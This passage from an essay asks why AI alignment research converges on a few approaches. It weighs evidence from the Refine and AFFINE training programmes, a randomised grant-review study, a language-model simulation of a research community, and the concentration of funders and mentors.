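Shimi blamed the failure on recruitment, selection and the programme itself. He had advertised on rationalist and effective altruist websites and chat groups, so a linguist or a sociologist was very unlikely to join. He also thought he should have selected much harder for four traits: wanting to start conceptual work as soon as possible, tolerating the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating one's own ideas, and being able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants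 did well on these traits, but each needed to improve on at least one. He also wished the programme had started with more explicit exercises, an overview of existing research and an effort to find flaws in models of alignment.

### What five participants can show

Refine shows that supportive feedback doesn't guarantee variety. Shimi had reason to want his own programme to succeed, which makes his count of zero more believable. But five people are a very weak test. If a programme gave each participant a 20% chance of developing a radically different approach, a third of cohorts of five would still produce none. A count of zero would be surprising only if that chance were above about 45%. Refine also had no comparison group. If 2% of similar people develop such an approach without help, a programme that raised the rate tenfold could easily have had no successes among five participants.

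The count also came early. One participant, Tamsin Leake, became co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a non-profit announced in 2023. Its main project was QACI, a formal approach to alignment. Orthogonal works in agent foundations, an existing branch of alignment theory, so Shimi might still not have called QACI radically different. He may also have already counted it as one of the two independent ideas.

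The programme's reading, as well as its gentleness, could have affected the variety of approaches. Before it began, participants were due to read accounts of alignment by Wentworth, Hubinger, Christiano and other established researchers. Such reading is a sensible way to learn about a problem, but it also passes on the established ways of describing it, which Shimi was trying to avoid.

He recommended selecting people who could tolerate emotional difficulty, even though he was offering them support, presumably because independent researchers face insecure income and long periods without clear progress however kind their critics are. This fits the earlier assumption that even a gentle filter selects somewhat for thick skin. He also recommended more fault-finding at the start, which means a more demanding standard that a supportive mentor can apply without being harsh.

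Shimi also came to doubt the goal. He decided that training people to find new approaches left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. More approaches help a field only if some of the added ones are worth pursuing.

### A seminar that tried to remove the pressure to produce

The AFFINE seminar, held near Prague in April and May 2026, tried to make room for unusual thinking by removing the pressure to produce research. In its call for applications, AFFINE particularly sought newcomers and planned to have them teach each other what they learned. Its funding pitch, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), said that applicants didn't need to understand AI safety already. The organisers also hired someone to help participants with demotivation and the emotional weight of the subject.

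Thirty people took part. According to the organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE*, participants didn't believe the assurance that nobody would judge them on output, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One attendee recalled that the organisers called a compulsory meeting halfway through and told everyone to stop because they were focusing far too much on "legible output", meaning work that outsiders can easily recognise and assess. The organisers say it finally helped to state plainly that they wanted ambitious theory on which nobody could make much progress in a month.

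The participants had some reason to be suspicious. The call for applications had said that, if funding allowed, about ten of the most promising people would continue to a year-long fellowship, and that the organisers would choose them partly for how well they collaborated. People who know that organisers may later choose among them will naturally try to impress.

The episode suggests that newcomers feel pressure to do safe, recognisable work even in a friendly setting. It doesn't show whether relieving that pressure leads to more varied research, because the organisers didn't count new approaches and admit they can't measure how freely people thought. A month later, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10, but thirty people could all understand a problem better and still agree on how to approach it.

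### How reviewers treat unfamiliar work

Grant review provides firmer evidence on whether critics dislike unfamiliar ideas. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) helped run a real competition for research ideas at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers. The reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them, producing 2,130 scores.

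The researchers separated two kinds of unfamiliarity. A proposal was distant from a reviewer if its subject keywords had little in common with those of the reviewer's own papers. It was novel if it combined keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A conventional diabetes proposal might therefore be distant from a cancer specialist without being novel.

Reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work, scoring the closest about one point lower than the most distant. Because reviewers were assigned at random, distance itself probably caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts gave lower scores because they noticed more problems. The result counts against the prediction that critics are harshest on unfamiliar work. By analogy, someone who has spent years on ARC's vault problem will spot a human simulator immediately, but may miss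 an equally serious flaw in a proposal that borrows from economics.

By contrast, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, with other features held equal. The most novel fifth accounted for the drop, and a little novelty raised scores. If alignment critics behave the same way, a newcomer with a modest variation on a known idea will do better than one with a completely new framework, which readers may misunderstand.

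This second result is much less secure. The researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, and the estimate rests on 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. Before they adjusted for topic, author and other features, the difference was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They also couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

The study measured scores, not tone, so it can't show whether reviewers are ruder about unfamiliar work. But a rejection can remove an approach even if its author stays in the field. Boudreau and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers abandon a third to a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research behind them.

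### A simulated research community

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studied the longer-term consequences by simulating researchers with a language model. Over ten simulated years, these researchers chose topics, submitted papers, reviewed one another and competed for grants. Conferences accepted 48.0% of the papers closest to their authors' recent work and 21.8% of those furthest from it. The distant papers that were accepted received about twice as many citations.

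In the simulation, 41% of the researchers steered towards distant topics were still active after ten years, compared with about 53% of the others. Communities made up mostly of these explorers began with a wide range of topics but lost many people. Over the decade, their topics were slightly less varied than in communities where most people moved only to neighbouring topics, by an average of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The explorers' variety therefore brought no lasting advantage. A field could likewise attract many contrarians and still lose its variety if they left quickly enough.

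The simulation is weak evidence about real critics, and the gap in acceptance rates is particularly hard to interpret. Reviewers saw a paper's title, abstract and topics but not its author's earlier work, so they can't have objected to an author's change of topic. The simulated authors also picked existing papers from an archive instead of writing their own, and those who moved to distant topics may simply have picked papers that reviewers liked less.

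The instructions probably magnified the difference too. Reviewers had to give more than 60% of papers a score of about 2.5 or lower out of 5, which bunched the scores together. The average score fell only from 2.45 for the closest papers to 2.28 for the most distant, but when each conference accepts a fixed share of papers with similar scores, a small difference can decide many cases. The same model also played every reviewer, so any quirk in its scoring affected the whole community.

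Even a perfect simulation of this kind would not test the claim about thick skin, because the simulated researchers left when they ran out of money, not when a review hurt them. Researchers can also move away from their own past work without moving away from the field's. For example, a theorist with an eccentric approach who switches to a popular experimental topic has moved far from their earlier work but become more conventional.

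### Money, mentors and tractable problems

Funding could make alignment research uniform even if every critic were polite. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, the magazine's main funder, had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the risks of advanced AI. The article argues that research gathers in a few clusters when a small circle of donors and researchers shares buildings, friends and assumptions.

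An unusual idea is much more likely to get funding if several funders judge it independently. If the idea has a 10% chance of persuading any one funder, an applicant who can try five such funders has a 41% chance of getting money. If all five share the same opinions, the chance stays close to 10%.

In 2026, after winding down Coordinal Research, a start-up that tried to build a platform for automating safety research, its founder said that non-profit funding favours "research credentials and known/agreed-on bets" while investors favour security products, so neither supports enough work that wouldn't happen anyway. There was effectively one big funder to convince. Coefficient Giving showed interest in a budget but turned down a request for $1 million because the founder had too little research experience.

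This account shows how a courteous refusal can end a project, but it is a poor example of a funder suppressing an unfamiliar approach. Nobody in it was contemptuous, and people at a conference had been interested in the idea. The founder admits to attempting too much and showing the work to almost no one, and a friend who tried the product couldn't work out how to use it. AI companies were also building similar tools faster than the start-up could.

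Researchers are also drawn to problems that yield quick results. The AFFINE organisers argue that easily assessed work earns status and funding, and that most training programmes expect such work within months. A newcomer can produce it fastest by accepting an existing description of the problem and running experiments within it. Johannes Mayer, who later mentored at the seminar, described the same difficulty in a comment on the funding pitch. Even without hostile criticism, his students tended to drift towards a tractable but unimportant problem, or to go off and study mathematics, where the path was at least clear.

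Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal parts produce its behaviour, combines these attractions. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, the researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest misguided and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Jobs, grants and mentors seem to have drawn people to the field, and nothing suggests that harsh replies to their other ideas drove them there.

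Mentors can make the field both gentler and more uniform. Ana's friend protects her from harsh replies by suggesting repairs to her proposals, and those repairs will naturally fit the friend's own approach. Ben gets no such help, but nobody steers him toward their own approach either. If Shimi is right about mentorship, giving every newcomer a kind adviser would keep more people in the field but not necessarily more approaches.

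Funding and tractability probably explain more of the uniformity than harsh criticism does, because they also affect the many researchers who never post a proposal on a forum. Harsh criticism is a more plausible cause in conceptual research, where other researchers' opinions matter so much. The causes can also reinforce each other there. A researcher living on savings may take a contemptuous reply as a sign that no funder will ever support the idea, while a salaried researcher who gets the same reply can keep working.
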